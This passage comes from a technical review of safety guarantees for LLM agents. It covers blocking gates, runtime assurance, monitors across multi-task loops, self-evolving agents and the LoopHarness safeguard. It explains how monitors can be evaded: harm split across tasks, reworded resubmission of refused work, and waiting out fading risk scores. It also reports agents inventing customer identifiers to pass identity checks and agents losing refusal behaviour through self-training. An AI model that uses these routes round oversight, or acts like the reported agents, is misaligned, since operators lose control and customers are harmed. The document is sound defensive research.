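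Reddy and colleagues found that blocking can raise task success. They put four of their deterministic checks in front of an airline's customer-service tools. Across 50 tasks with five trials each, the success rate of the small model gpt-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks that succeeded in all five trials rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new trials per task gave almost the same gain in success rate. A newer model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

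Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks, with the same model acting as planner, actor and verifier. Blocking caught up to 94% of rule-breaking actions (elsewhere the paper gives this figure as a share of episodes), yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 21% of episodes on the simpler tasks and almost none on complex retail tasks. The extra planning and checking also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

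*Toward Safe LLM Agents* treats this as the most consequential empirical finding in its review, but notes that it rests on a single study and needs independent replication. The 5% is the rate of safe completions with blocking. To work out how many safe completions the blocking prevented, we would also need the rate without it.

The three studies disagree in large part because the actions they blocked would have affected the task differently. Reddy and colleagues count a run as successful if the database ends in the correct state. A forbidden cancellation makes that impossible, so blocking it keeps success possible, and sometimes the task only requires the agent to refuse. In one case, where a customer lies to obtain a cancellation, agents with the gates responded correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, most violations by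 the more successful agents were invented customer identifiers, which the agents used to get past a required identity check. After that call is blocked, the agent still has to obtain the real identifier.

The agents also differed in how they could respond to a refusal. The evacuation planner had a programmed response to each kind of refusal, and it recovered in 80.5% of the episodes that had one. A language model has to work out the response itself. On one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five trials.

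The quality of the checks also matters. Reddy and colleagues' gate on cancellations accounted for nearly all of the improvement they measured, and all 161 of its refusals were correct, but their gate on baggage was right in only 2 of 42. In a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden requests, gates were redundant, and success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Sah and colleagues relied on a small model's judgement. After three refusals, their software accepted the agent's last proposal by default so that the episode could continue, though their audit counts any resulting violation as unsafe. Reddy and colleagues' software also fails open if a gate crashes.

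Finally, the 5% and the 42% measure different things because the studies define success differently. Sah and colleagues require a run without any violation, while Reddy and colleagues check only the final database, so a run that breaks a rule without leaving a trace there can still count as a success.

Even a gate that never stops a harmless task from finishing can slow it down. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a language model with 3 billion parameters, in 12 episodes per condition. Under attack, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 episodes without the gate and in none with it. But the gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode when there was no attack, compared with 2.4 under attack.

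### Switching to a simple controller

A system that can't wait for a better proposal needs something else to take over. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified advanced controller runs the system until a monitor hands control to a simple one that engineers trust. Such designs are generally called runtime assurance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes their use in spacecraft docking, aircraft taxiing and collision avoidance.

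The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A rule that lets the untrusted controller act whenever its next state is safe can fail, as Miller and colleagues show with a three-state example. The untrusted controller moves from the starting state to a second state, which is safe, but from which both controllers lead to the unsafe state. The rule permits the first move, and by the time the trusted controller takes over, it can't prevent the failure. Looking ahead ten steps doesn't solve this, because the path to the unsafe state could be eleven steps long.

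The monitor should instead keep the system in a recoverable set $R$, which contains no unsafe states and which the trusted controller never leaves if it takes over there. The untrusted controller may act only if the next state is in $R$. If the system starts in $R$, it stays there whichever controller acts, so it is always safe.

For the maintenance agent, the trusted controller might be a short script that restores the last backup. The recoverable set is then the set of states in which the script can reach a complete backup. Deleting that backup destroys no customer data, so a check for data loss would allow it. The monitor still has to block the deletion, because it would take the system out of the recoverable set.

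This rule can be too cautious. Miller and colleagues change the example so that the untrusted controller returns from the second state to the first. It could now run forever without harm, but the trusted controller would still fail from the second state, so the rule never lets the untrusted one act. To find better rules, they train a switching policy by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for each step on which the untrusted controller runs, and entering an unsafe state costs

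$$p=-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards, and $n$ is the number of states. All the rewards of a run together can't exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In a deterministic system, a policy that looks only at the current state and ever reaches an unsafe one does so within $n$ steps, so the penalty outweighs everything it could earn. A total of zero or more therefore proves that the run is safe.

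In practice, the length of an episode replaces $n$. With a reward of 1 per step, a discount of 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about −1,485, while the discounted rewards can add up to at most 200. In simulated scenarios with cars and aircraft, the learned policies were always safe and often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than the usual look-ahead methods did. Those methods sometimes caused collisions, though in two scenarios the more cautious of them used the untrusted controller more than the learned policies did. The proof needs the exact total for the run. The evidence that the trained networks are safe comes from simulations with a limited number of starting positions.

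A trusted controller also has to exist. Restoring a backup is a simple procedure that engineers can test, but there is no obvious equivalent for a half-finished negotiation with a customer.

### Learning to recover

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train the fallback and the monitor together. Their guardrail, ReGuard, reads the same text as the agent. It estimates whether the agent could still avoid failure after a proposed action, and replaces the action if not.

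The training uses a margin $\ell(s)$, which measures how far the state $s$ is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The value of a situation is the smallest margin on the best possible course from there:

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\ell(s_t)$$

Here $z$ is the guardrail's internal representation of the text so far and $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions. Positive values are now good. Suppose driving straight on leaves a car three metres from the nearest obstacle, but even the best steering afterwards would take it half a metre into one. The action scores −0.5 before any collision, whereas a monitor that checked only the next position would measure three metres of clearance.

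The guardrail learns a score $Q$ for each action from simulated runs, by repeatedly adjusting it towards

$$Q(z,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s')+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\;\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ and $z'$ follow the action $a$. The minimum keeps the worst margin along the way, as the value function in reach-avoid analysis does. The discount $\gamma$ makes standard learning methods applicable. The same score then does both jobs. If the agent's proposal scores above zero, it goes ahead, and otherwise the guardrail replaces it with an action chosen for its high score. Pandya and colleagues call their algorithm reach-avoid, although this equation has no term for reaching a target and covers only avoidance.

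ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters. In the main simulation, it steers a car past obstacles towards a goal, using only a written description of its position and surroundings and choosing between left, right and straight on. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail drive by itself:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
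| Same training, with access to the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may not hold for later models. ReGuard also has a serious weakness as a monitor. It overestimates its ability to recover, so it detected only 56% of the actions after which its own fallback would fail.

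They then used ReGuard as a shield around three other Llama models. For comparison, they trained a LlamaGuard-style monitor, which predicts whether the next action will cause a failure and stops the run if it does. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it stopped a run, when a real car would still be moving. Its success rate was no better than that of the models with no guardrail, while ReGuard's was the highest in every case.

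Adding a good fallback to the LlamaGuard monitor barely helped. Pandya and colleagues' fallback reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but the monitor switched to it only after a collision had become unavoidable. The same failure occurs in Miller and colleagues' three-state example.

In the second simulation, a shopping agent must bring an overfull cart below $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts and the untrained Llama models with four or five, but eight carts are too few to establish much.

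In the third, ReGuard advises a simulated human driver, played by another language model. As a shield, it gave advice on 62.1% of steps and raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that listened only to urgent-sounding advice, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. This tests persuasion more than judgement, because the researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre and it only had to word the advice.

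The method needs a simulator that reliably reports when something has gone wrong. A driving simulator can measure the distance to a wall, but a company would struggle to simulate how its customers, suppliers and bank react to every email its agent might send. The guardrail also learns one fixed definition of failure, so a guardrail trained to protect a budget doesn't protect customer records.

### Asking for help

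If nobody can build a simulator or a trusted controller, the system can ask a person for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often it would need to ask. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees in effect try everything and learn from their mistakes, which doesn't work if a single mistake can be irreparable. In the paper's model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over all rounds.

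The agent may ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Intuitively, if past answers give no information about the next situation, an agent that stops asking has to guess, and it eventually guesses wrong.

The positive result assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class an algorithm could learn if mistakes were recoverable. Under that assumption, an algorithm exists whose rate of questions and regret (its shortfall compared with the mentor) both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments where some moves can't be reversed. The agent mostly follows a default algorithm that works well when no catastrophe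 is possible, and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

Over $T$ rounds, that agent asks $o(T)$ questions, so the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If it grew as $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million. The rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but the agent would never stop asking. The result also gives little information about the early rounds, when nearly everything is unfamiliar.

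Questions can arrive in bursts even when their average rate is low. Suppose ten people can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour together, and a fleet normally sends 200 an hour. If an outage raises that to 1,000, then after an hour 400 requests are waiting and a new one waits 40 minutes. The theory counts questions and assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, an assumption that failed in San Francisco.

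An agent that asks for help therefore needs to stop in a state that stays safe while it waits. The maintenance agent can leave a €40 refund until morning, when someone is there to approve it. It can't wait halfway through a migration with the customer table locked, so it has to ask before it takes the lock.

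## Why guarantees for single tasks do not cover the outer loop

An agent that asks for approval before it locks a table can complete one migration safely. But the maintenance process runs every night, and nobody knows on Monday which task it will choose on Thursday.

### From one task to a sequence

A guarantee for a single task depends on six things: the start state, the target set, the avoid set, the model of the environment, the horizon and the risk bound. For task $i$, call them $x_i$, $G_i$, $B_i$, $M_i$, $T_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$. The avoidance half of the guarantee is then

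$$\Pr\nolimits_{M_i}\big[\text{a run from } x_i \text{ enters } B_i \text{ within } T_i \text{ steps}\big]\le\varepsilon_i$$

and the reach half sets a minimum for the probability of entering $G_i$ first.

After task $i$, the outer loop chooses the next task on the basis of everything that has happened so far. Its choice determines $G_{i+1}$ and may change the avoid set and the tools. It does not determine the start state, which is whatever task $i$ left behind plus whatever other people have changed since. For the maintenance agent, two nights might compare like this:

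| | Monday: the postcode bug | Thursday: refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | A clean branch and a recent backup | Whatever three nights of tasks left behind |
| Target set | The form accepts Irish postcodes | Every justified refund is paid |
| Avoid set | Customer records are lost | Also: an unauthorized payment has been made |
| Environment model | Logs of the file and database tools | No logs of the payment tool |
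| Horizon | 50 tool calls | 50 more |
| Risk bound | 1% | Another 1% |

The operator wants one guarantee for the whole run. If $B$ contains everything the operator wants never to happen, the requirement over $N$ tasks is

$$\Pr\big[\text{the loop enters } B \text{ during any of its } N \text{ tasks}\big]\le\varepsilon$$

One way to get a guarantee for the outer loop is to combine $N$ single-task guarantees. This works if every task starts in a state its guarantee covers, every $B_i$ contains all of $B$, every model is accurate, and the risk bounds add up to at most $\varepsilon$. A loop that chooses its own tasks can break each of these conditions.

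### What carries over

The avoidance half of the guarantee still holds when the only change is that the system chooses its own tasks. Baheri and Wei's bound applies to every controller behind the shield, including an outer loop with an agent inside it. At each step this combination produces a tool call, and the shield permits or forbids the call regardless of who chose the task. If the shield stops the agent from deleting customer records while fixing the postcode bug, it also stops the agent from deleting them while replacing the payment library on its own initiative.

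This holds as long as the avoid set, the tools, the permissions, the chosen facts and the environment's behaviour stay the same. The total number of steps also needs a limit, and the engineer has to compute the bound for that total. A hundred tasks of 50 calls each need a bound for 5,000 steps.

The calculation also needs a different value for the risk at the end of a task. The single-task version sets this risk to zero because nothing more happens after a run halts, but in a loop the next task begins. The risk at the end of a task is therefore the risk from the worst state in which the next task could start, calculated over the remaining steps. The model must also include anything other people can do to the system between tasks.

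The reach half cannot be stated in such general terms. A guarantee that the agent can fix the postcode form does not cover refunds. Likewise, Soteria needs a new plan and a new proof for each request.

### The task decides what is forbidden

Whether a €40 refund is harm depends on whether someone authorized it. When a human assigns a single task, the assignment helps show whether the refund was authorized, but a task that the loop assigns itself is not evidence of what the operator wants.

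Suppose the company's rule is that a payment is authorized if the current task calls for it. Anyone who can file an issue can then write "customer 4417 is owed €40", and once the loop picks that issue, the refund is no longer in the avoid set $B_i$, which changes with the task. The agent never makes an "unauthorized" payment, so the guarantee holds, but it doesn't prevent the agent from paying a false claim. Wu and colleagues list this among the threats specific to loops. A malicious item enters the queue looking like ordinary backlog, typically by claiming a level of trust that its channel doesn't support.

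An old approval can cause the same problem without an attacker. One of the four facts in Baheri and Wei's file system is whether the agent has obtained confirmation for its change. A yes-or-no fact is enough in an episode with one change, but if a loop carries it over to the next task, the shield will permit a second change that nobody confirmed. Clearing the fact at the start of each task prevents this, but the engineer has to distinguish facts about the task, such as the user's confirmation, from facts about the world, such as the existence of a backup, which should carry over.

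Wu and colleagues treat authorization as a property of the operator that the software never observes directly. The software can check only recorded evidence, such as where a work item came from and whether the action falls within the permitted scope. An action can pass all these checks even if the operator would have refused it. For example, the operator may allow refunds of up to €500 a day to settle complaints, and the loop may start refunding everyone who leaves a bad review. To block these refunds, the shield would need information from outside the loop that distinguishes them from the intended ones.

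### One task's end is the next task's start

Two tasks can each be safe and feasible from a good starting state, yet fail when run in sequence. Suppose one issue in the tracker is to migrate the customer database, and another is to free up disk space by deleting old backups. The shield from the earlier example forbids migrating without a backup.

If the loop picks the migration first, the agent starts with a backup and succeeds within three steps with probability 0.99. It can then delete the backups. If the loop picks the cleanup first, the agent deletes the backups, which loses no customer data and completes the task. If other files have filled the disk by the time the migration starts, the agent can't make a new backup, so its only remaining action is HALT and its probability of success is zero.

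In general, let $E_i$ be the set of states in which task $i$ can end, and let $RA_{i+1}$ be the reach-avoid set of the next task. The sequence works from every possible ending if

$$E_i\subseteq RA_{i+1}$$

for each $i$. The set $E_i$ is larger than the target set, because it also includes the states in which the agent gave up or the gate halted it. A half-finished migration is a possible start state for whatever the loop picks next.

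The backward calculation of Hirsch and colleagues would make the first task end in a state where the second can begin, but a loop can't use it if its next task will come from issues that haven't been filed yet. The alternative is to require every task to end in a state from which any permitted task is feasible. That requirement may be too strict if the tasks have little in common, since one may need the old tables and another may need them removed.

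### Small risks accumulate

If each task carries a 5% risk of harm, independently of the others, the probability of harm in at least one of $N$ tasks is $1-0.95^N$. For fourteen tasks, it is 51%. In the migration example, the worst controller the shield permits has a 1.02% chance of destroying data within three steps. If the loop performs a hundred such migrations, each from the same starting state, that controller has about a 64% chance of destroying data at least once.

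Wu and colleagues show that the same formula gives a lower limit on the total risk even when iterations aren't independent, provided the loop never halts and the risk of each iteration is at least 5% given everything that came before. The total risk can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, however the tasks depend on each other, so a hundred tasks at 0.01% each carry a total risk of at most 1%.

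A certificate gives an upper limit on risk. Repeated use raises that limit and makes it less informative, but doesn't show that harm is likely. With 1,000 observations per pair, the certified risk of a single migration was 6.6%, although the exact value was 1.0%. Over a hundred migrations, the corresponding limit is 99.9%.

The risk from real attacks need not accumulate at a steady rate either. Wu and colleagues attacked loops of different lengths that had only a single-task safeguard. The attacker succeeded in 2.9% of loops with five iterations and in 6.2% of loops with ten or twenty. If the risk per iteration were constant, the five-iteration figure would imply about 11% after twenty. The formula therefore cannot replace measuring how a particular loop behaves.

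Lowering the risk per task postpones the problem. Keeping the total risk below 5% over a hundred tasks leaves each task a budget of 0.05%. Even if the migration tool never failed, getting the statistical margin alone down to that budget would require about 12 million observations. With no limit on the number of tasks, the budgets have to keep shrinking. They could start at 2.5% and halve with each task, which adds up to 5%, but the tenth task would then have a budget of about 0.005%.

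The risk of relying on unrepresentative logs can also accumulate across tasks. A single certificate at 95% confidence has one 5% chance that its logs were unrepresentative, however many tasks it covers. If an engineer instead gathers new logs and computes a new certificate for each task, every certificate has its own 5% chance.

A zero bound on the probability of harm stays zero however many tasks the loop runs. Such a bound is possible when no sequence of permitted actions can lead to harm through any of the outcomes on the engineer's list, whatever their probabilities. In a model with $n$ states, any possible harm can occur within $n$ steps, so a zero bound for $n$ steps holds for any number of steps. Forbidding every deletion of customer records achieves this if deletion is the only way to lose them. The loop can then run for years without losing a record, as long as the list of outcomes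 remains complete and the shield remains in place. But it can never do a task that requires deleting a record, such as fulfilling a customer's request for erasure under privacy law.

### Harm spread over several tasks

Suppose one issue requires realistic test data, and the agent exports 500 customer addresses to an internal folder. A week later, another issue requires the agent to publish the test files so that outside contributors can run the tests. The company permits both actions, but together they put customers' addresses on the internet.

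A monitor that examines each task separately and keeps no record of it will probably miss this. Wu and colleagues call the general pattern per-trajectory reset, in which the safeguard returns its risk scores, permissions and checkpoints to fixed initial values at the start of each episode. Memory would solve the problem in this example, because a monitor with a record of the export could recognize the file when the agent tried to publish it.

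In a harder case, remembering the transcripts doesn't help. Suppose the agent runs a script called "make test addresses", which prints "500 addresses written". In the harmless version the script invents the addresses, but in the harmful version it copies them from the customer database because someone has changed a setting elsewhere. In both versions, the agent and the monitor see the same command and message, and a week later the same request to publish the file.

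Wu and colleagues prove that no monitor can distinguish the two versions from such views. Let $V_i$ be everything the monitor sees in iteration $i$, including the task, the actions, their results and any memory that the agent recalls. The monitor applies some rule $M_i$ to $V_i$ and either raises an alarm or doesn't. The premise is that the whole sequence of views has the same probability distribution in the harmful and the harmless case:

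$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{harmful}}(V_1,\dots,V_N)=\Pr\nolimits_{\text{harmless}}(V_1,\dots,V_N)$$

For a finite number of possible views, the proof takes four steps:

1. Take any particular sequence of views $v=(v_1,\dots,v_N)$. The rules determine whether the monitor raises an alarm somewhere in it. Let $H(v)$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. This number depends only on the views, so it is the same in both cases.
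2. The probability of an alarm in the harmful case is the sum of $\Pr_{\text{harmful}}(v)\,H(v)$ over all sequences $v$.
3. The probability of an alarm in the harmless case is the sum of $\Pr_{\text{harmless}}(v)\,H(v)$.
4. By the premise, the two probabilities of each $v$ are equal, so the two sums are equal.

The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful runs also raises an alarm in 99% of the harmless ones. A larger model doesn't change this, because the proof holds for any decision rule. If the monitor uses random numbers, they count as part of its input, so the premise has to hold for the views and the random numbers together.

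The theorem depends almost entirely on its premise that the complete sequence of views has the same distribution, which is much stronger than requiring each message to look innocent. The first address example doesn't meet this premise if the monitor can see that the agent exported real addresses and then published the same file. Wu and colleagues point out that resetting the monitor doesn't guarantee the premise either, because an agent's recalled memory can bring old evidence back into view. They don't claim that their own test attack, which assembles a harmful payload over several iterations, satisfies the premise. The theorem therefore establishes a limit on what monitoring can do, but not how often real loops reach that limit.

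The limit weakens gradually if the premise is only approximately true. By the same argument, the detection and false-alarm rates can differ by at most half the $L_1$ distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.1, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect at most 6% of the harmful runs.

When the premise does hold, the monitor needs evidence from another source. Storing the same views for longer can't help, because the stored views also have the same distribution in both cases. In the script example, a record of changed settings would help. Wu and colleagues prove that a monitor is perfect if it uses an outside check that comes out positive in every harmful run and in no harmless one. This is true almost by definition, and the hard part is finding such a check, which must also come before publication.

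### New tools have no logs

When the loop picks the refund issue, the agent needs a payment tool it has never used. With 16 states, one new tool adds 16 unobserved state-action pairs to the table in Baheri and Wei's method. A shield with a small risk budget must then forbid the tool in every reachable state where the engineer has listed an unauthorized payment as a possible outcome.

Accounting for a new kind of harm takes more work than adding a new tool. To distinguish authorized from unauthorized payments, the engineer has to add a fact to the state, which doubles the number of states from 16 to 32. The old logs are useful for the new table only if someone can work out from them whether that fact was true at each step. Otherwise, the engineer has no usable data even for the familiar actions.

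The agent also can't gather the missing data by working, because the shield blocks the actions that would produce it. Someone has to collect it in a test environment that responds like the real one, or under human supervision. A maintenance process that deals with the same ten kinds of issue will eventually have enough data for all of them. But if every night brings a new kind of task, the shield may correctly permit nothing but HALT on most nights, which leaves the loop useless.

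An incomplete list of outcomes is worse, because the shield may permit an action it should forbid. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (2026), a position paper, argues that the possible failures of such agents are open-ended, so nobody can list them at design time. An engineer can at least try to list them for a file system with six actions, but a loop that may pick any issue would require the engineer to anticipate the tasks as well as the ways they can go wrong.

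### A halt that does not last

HALT is meant to end the run and hand control to a human, but at two in the morning the maintenance company has nobody on duty. The outer loop records that the refund task failed and returns to the tracker, where the refund issue is still open. Picking it again would be sensible after a network fault, and the loop may have no record that a safety check caused the failure.

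If the shield is a fixed table that correctly forbids the refund, it will also forbid a second attempt. Restarting is dangerous when the check can err. In Baheri and Wei's tests with language models, the software blocked a forbidden call, asked the model again, and halted the episode on the fourth refusal in a row. Under that rule, the earlier gate, which lets through one forbidden attempt in 200, would allow a refund with a probability of about 2% per episode. But the loop resets the refusal count every night, so over a month of nightly restarts the chance of at least one refund rises to about 45%.

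An attacker can exploit this. Wu and colleagues describe a threat where someone resubmits rejected work, perhaps reworded, until the loop admits it. They also describe resubmitting work that the loop has already completed. If nobody has recorded that the refund went out, the agent may pay it twice, and each payment may look legitimate by itself.

Stopping the outer loop too would restore the meaning of HALT, but one refused refund would keep the loop from fixing the postcode form. The alternative is to remember the refusal and block only related work. That requires safety state that outlasts the episode and a way to recognize the same request when it is reworded.

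### Loops that change themselves

Some loops also change the agent between tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four parts that a loop can change: the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which the software calls the model and combines the results). Changing the weights, memory or workflow produces a new controller. A bound that covers every controller still holds after such a change, as long as the loop can't alter the shield, but new tools need a new certificate.

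Many agents have no such shield and rely at least partly on the model to refuse harmful requests. This kind of safety can erode when an agent trains itself. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) reports that one agent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training. The figures come from Shao and colleagues, who tested SEAgent, a loop that learns to operate a computer by choosing its own practice tasks based on its recent failures. They compared it with its starting model, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, on RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky situations in computer use that applies fixed rules to determine whether an agent has completed an unsafe action.

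The original model sometimes refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training itself, the agent carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites. This is a single comparison using a small model that was already unsafe in two cases out of five, and some categories of risk did not get worse. It shows that self-training can reduce safety, but it is a poor estimate of how much safety other systems would lose.

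Memory alone can also make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, SE-Agent, distil lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With these lessons in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, although its weights were unchanged. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent's safety was stable for about 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60, so a safety test at round 50 would have given no warning. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have learned that refunds earn high ratings.

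In another test across eight models, agents that created a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. A workflow that the software had optimized for programming performance lowered the refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%. The workflow generated three answers and picked the best, which was often the most detailed and therefore the most harmful.

A later paper, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), supports the general finding. It tested agents that store experience from earlier tasks and retrieve the three most relevant items at each step. With DeepSeek-V3.2, attack success rose from 48.0% to 61.0% on a browser benchmark, and from 39.7% to 42.5% and from 24.5% to 36.4% on two others. The agents tested on household tasks had gathered experience only from harmless tasks, so the increase there didn't depend on malicious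 examples in memory.

*SEABench* (2026) found safety failures in 32% of attempts by agents that had changed themselves (1,105 of 3,435) and 24% of attempts by agents that hadn't (833 of 3,435). The benchmark puts agents under pressure designed to expose failures, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use. In all but one combination of model and changed component, the agents that had changed themselves also completed more tasks, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks would see an improvement.

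Simple repairs restore part of the lost safety. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training after self-training raised another model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that such a decline is inevitable in a society of agents that keeps evolving while isolated from outside correction. The paper proves that under isolation, the information that the agents' parameters contain about human safety standards can't increase from one round to the next. This result alone doesn't prove a decline, because the information could stay the same. The paper also describes a way in which safety could decline. If the agents train only on samples of their own output, the samples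 may omit rare but important cases, and nothing then maintains the right behaviour in those cases. This mechanism is plausible for agents that retrain in this way, but it doesn't apply to a rule in a shield that the agents can't modify.

Testing each change before accepting it runs into the accumulation problem again. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that accepts or rejects proposed changes to a model's parameters. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that it accepts the $n$th change if that change is unsafe, and $p_n$ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens asks for two things:

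$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}p_n=\infty$$

The first keeps the total risk finite, and the second ensures that improvement doesn't stop. If the gate judges changes by features that safe and unsafe ones share, a stricter threshold rejects more of both. Suppose the gate's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart, and the values of $\delta_n$ can total at most 1. If every proposed change is safe, the best possible gate accepts about 9 of the first 100. If the same total must cover 10,000 changes, it accepts about 33 of them, and if it must cover a million, about 87.

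This limit applies to gates that classify. A gate that accepts a change only with a proof that it is safe has $\delta_n=0$, so nothing accumulates, just as with a zero bound on the risk of a task. Scrivens proposes a proof based on distance. If the system's behaviour is at least $m$ away from the unsafe region, and changing the parameters by one unit moves the behaviour by at most $L$, then every change smaller than $m/L$ is safe. In a test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a gate accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones. However, the proof depended on an estimate of $L$, and a guarantee without one was possible only when far fewer parameters could change.

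Jiang considers it an open question whether a loop can preserve a safety property when no human input reaches its goals, feedback, updates or actions. A loop can do so for a narrow class of properties under the assumptions of the zero bound. Those assumptions are that people fix the avoid set, the facts and the shield before the loop starts, and that the loop can't change the shield or the tools. For example, the property could be "No customer record is ever deleted". The class excludes "No payment is made that the operator would have refused" unless the recorded facts include the operator's wishes, which may change after the loop has started.

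## Keeping safety state across tasks

If the gate blocks a refund on Thursday night, the outer loop should take that into account when it finds the same issue in the tracker on Friday. Wu and colleagues built LoopHarness to carry such information from one task to the next. It wraps around the inner loop's existing safeguards and keeps its own safety state for the whole run of the outer loop.

### The five components of LoopHarness

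In each iteration, LoopHarness verifies its stored memory, admits tasks, lets the agent work on them, judges the outcome, stores what it accepts, updates a risk score and decides whether to continue. Five components divide this work.

New tasks can enter the loop only through the intake check, which admits a task only if it stays within the scope the operator declared and its claimed level of trust is no higher than its channel supports. An issue posted in a public tracker under the finance department's name therefore fails. A refused task can return only with an authorization issued after the refusal. The software identifies returning tasks by the words they share with refused ones, so a thoroughly reworded task might get through. A single signed authorization must also cover both the action and its destination. Otherwise, an attacker could combine permission to pay refunds with permission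 to contact a particular account.

The retained risk score records evidence of an attack, such as a confirmed injected instruction, an unauthorized payment or a damaged memory file. Wu and colleagues deliberately exclude the size of an action's impact and a checker's inability to reach a verdict. If either counted, ordinary work would gradually shut the loop down. An authorized deletion of a thousand records, for example, gets a more intensive review because its impact is large, but it doesn't raise the score.

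The protected memory is an append-only log. Each entry carries a code computed from a secret key, the entry itself and the previous code, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of codes. Regular checkpoints also protect the length of the log, the risk score and the counters. If LoopHarness finds damage, it can restore an earlier version of the log but never earlier values of the counters, so an attacker can't refill a spent budget by corrupting the memory. Only trusted notes go back into the agent's context. A stored note can lose its trusted status automatically but can gain it only through a signed authorization.

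After each iteration, the stopping arbiter decides whether to accept the outcome. Fixed rules first compare the agent's claims with what the tools did. The arbiter may then query one language model. In difficult cases, this must be a different model from the agent's. If the arbiter detects an attack, the loop halts.

As the risk score rises, the governor reduces the agent's privileges for the next iteration, eventually to read-only access. It blocks sensitive tasks while the score is above a threshold set for them. It also limits how often the loop may complete the same task, which prevents it from paying the same refund twice. The governor keeps a budget for irreversible actions that the recorded rules reject or that come with evidence of an attack. Approved refunds don't use this budget. When the budget runs out or the risk score reaches its maximum, the governor halts the loop and calls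 the operator. It does this accounting after each task, so it limits further harm but may act too late to prevent the first harm.

### Why the risk score must not fade

At the end of iteration $i$, LoopHarness updates the risk score $\Xi_i$ as follows:

$$\Xi_i=\max\big(r_i,\;\gamma_i\,\Xi_{i-1}\big),\qquad \gamma_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if a structural flag has ever been raised}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

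Here $r_i$ is the strongest evidence of an attack in iteration $i$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. A structural flag marks a violation that software can detect without judgement, such as a forged source, a resubmission of refused work or a tampered log. After the first such flag, the score can rise but never fall, which Wu and colleagues call a latch.

Weak evidence of danger is often a false alarm, and a risk score that fades lets the system recover without a human. *DreamGuard* (2026), which monitors single runs, averages its risk scores over time in this way because they respond to weak early signs of danger.

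In an outer loop, however, an attacker can wait. Suppose evidence of strength $\rho$ arrives once, no more evidence follows, and a gate blocks a sensitive task while the score is at least $\theta$. Without the latch, the score after $k$ quiet iterations is $\gamma^k\rho$. The gate reopens when this falls below $\theta$, which first happens after

$$k^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(\rho/\theta)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\right\rfloor+1$$

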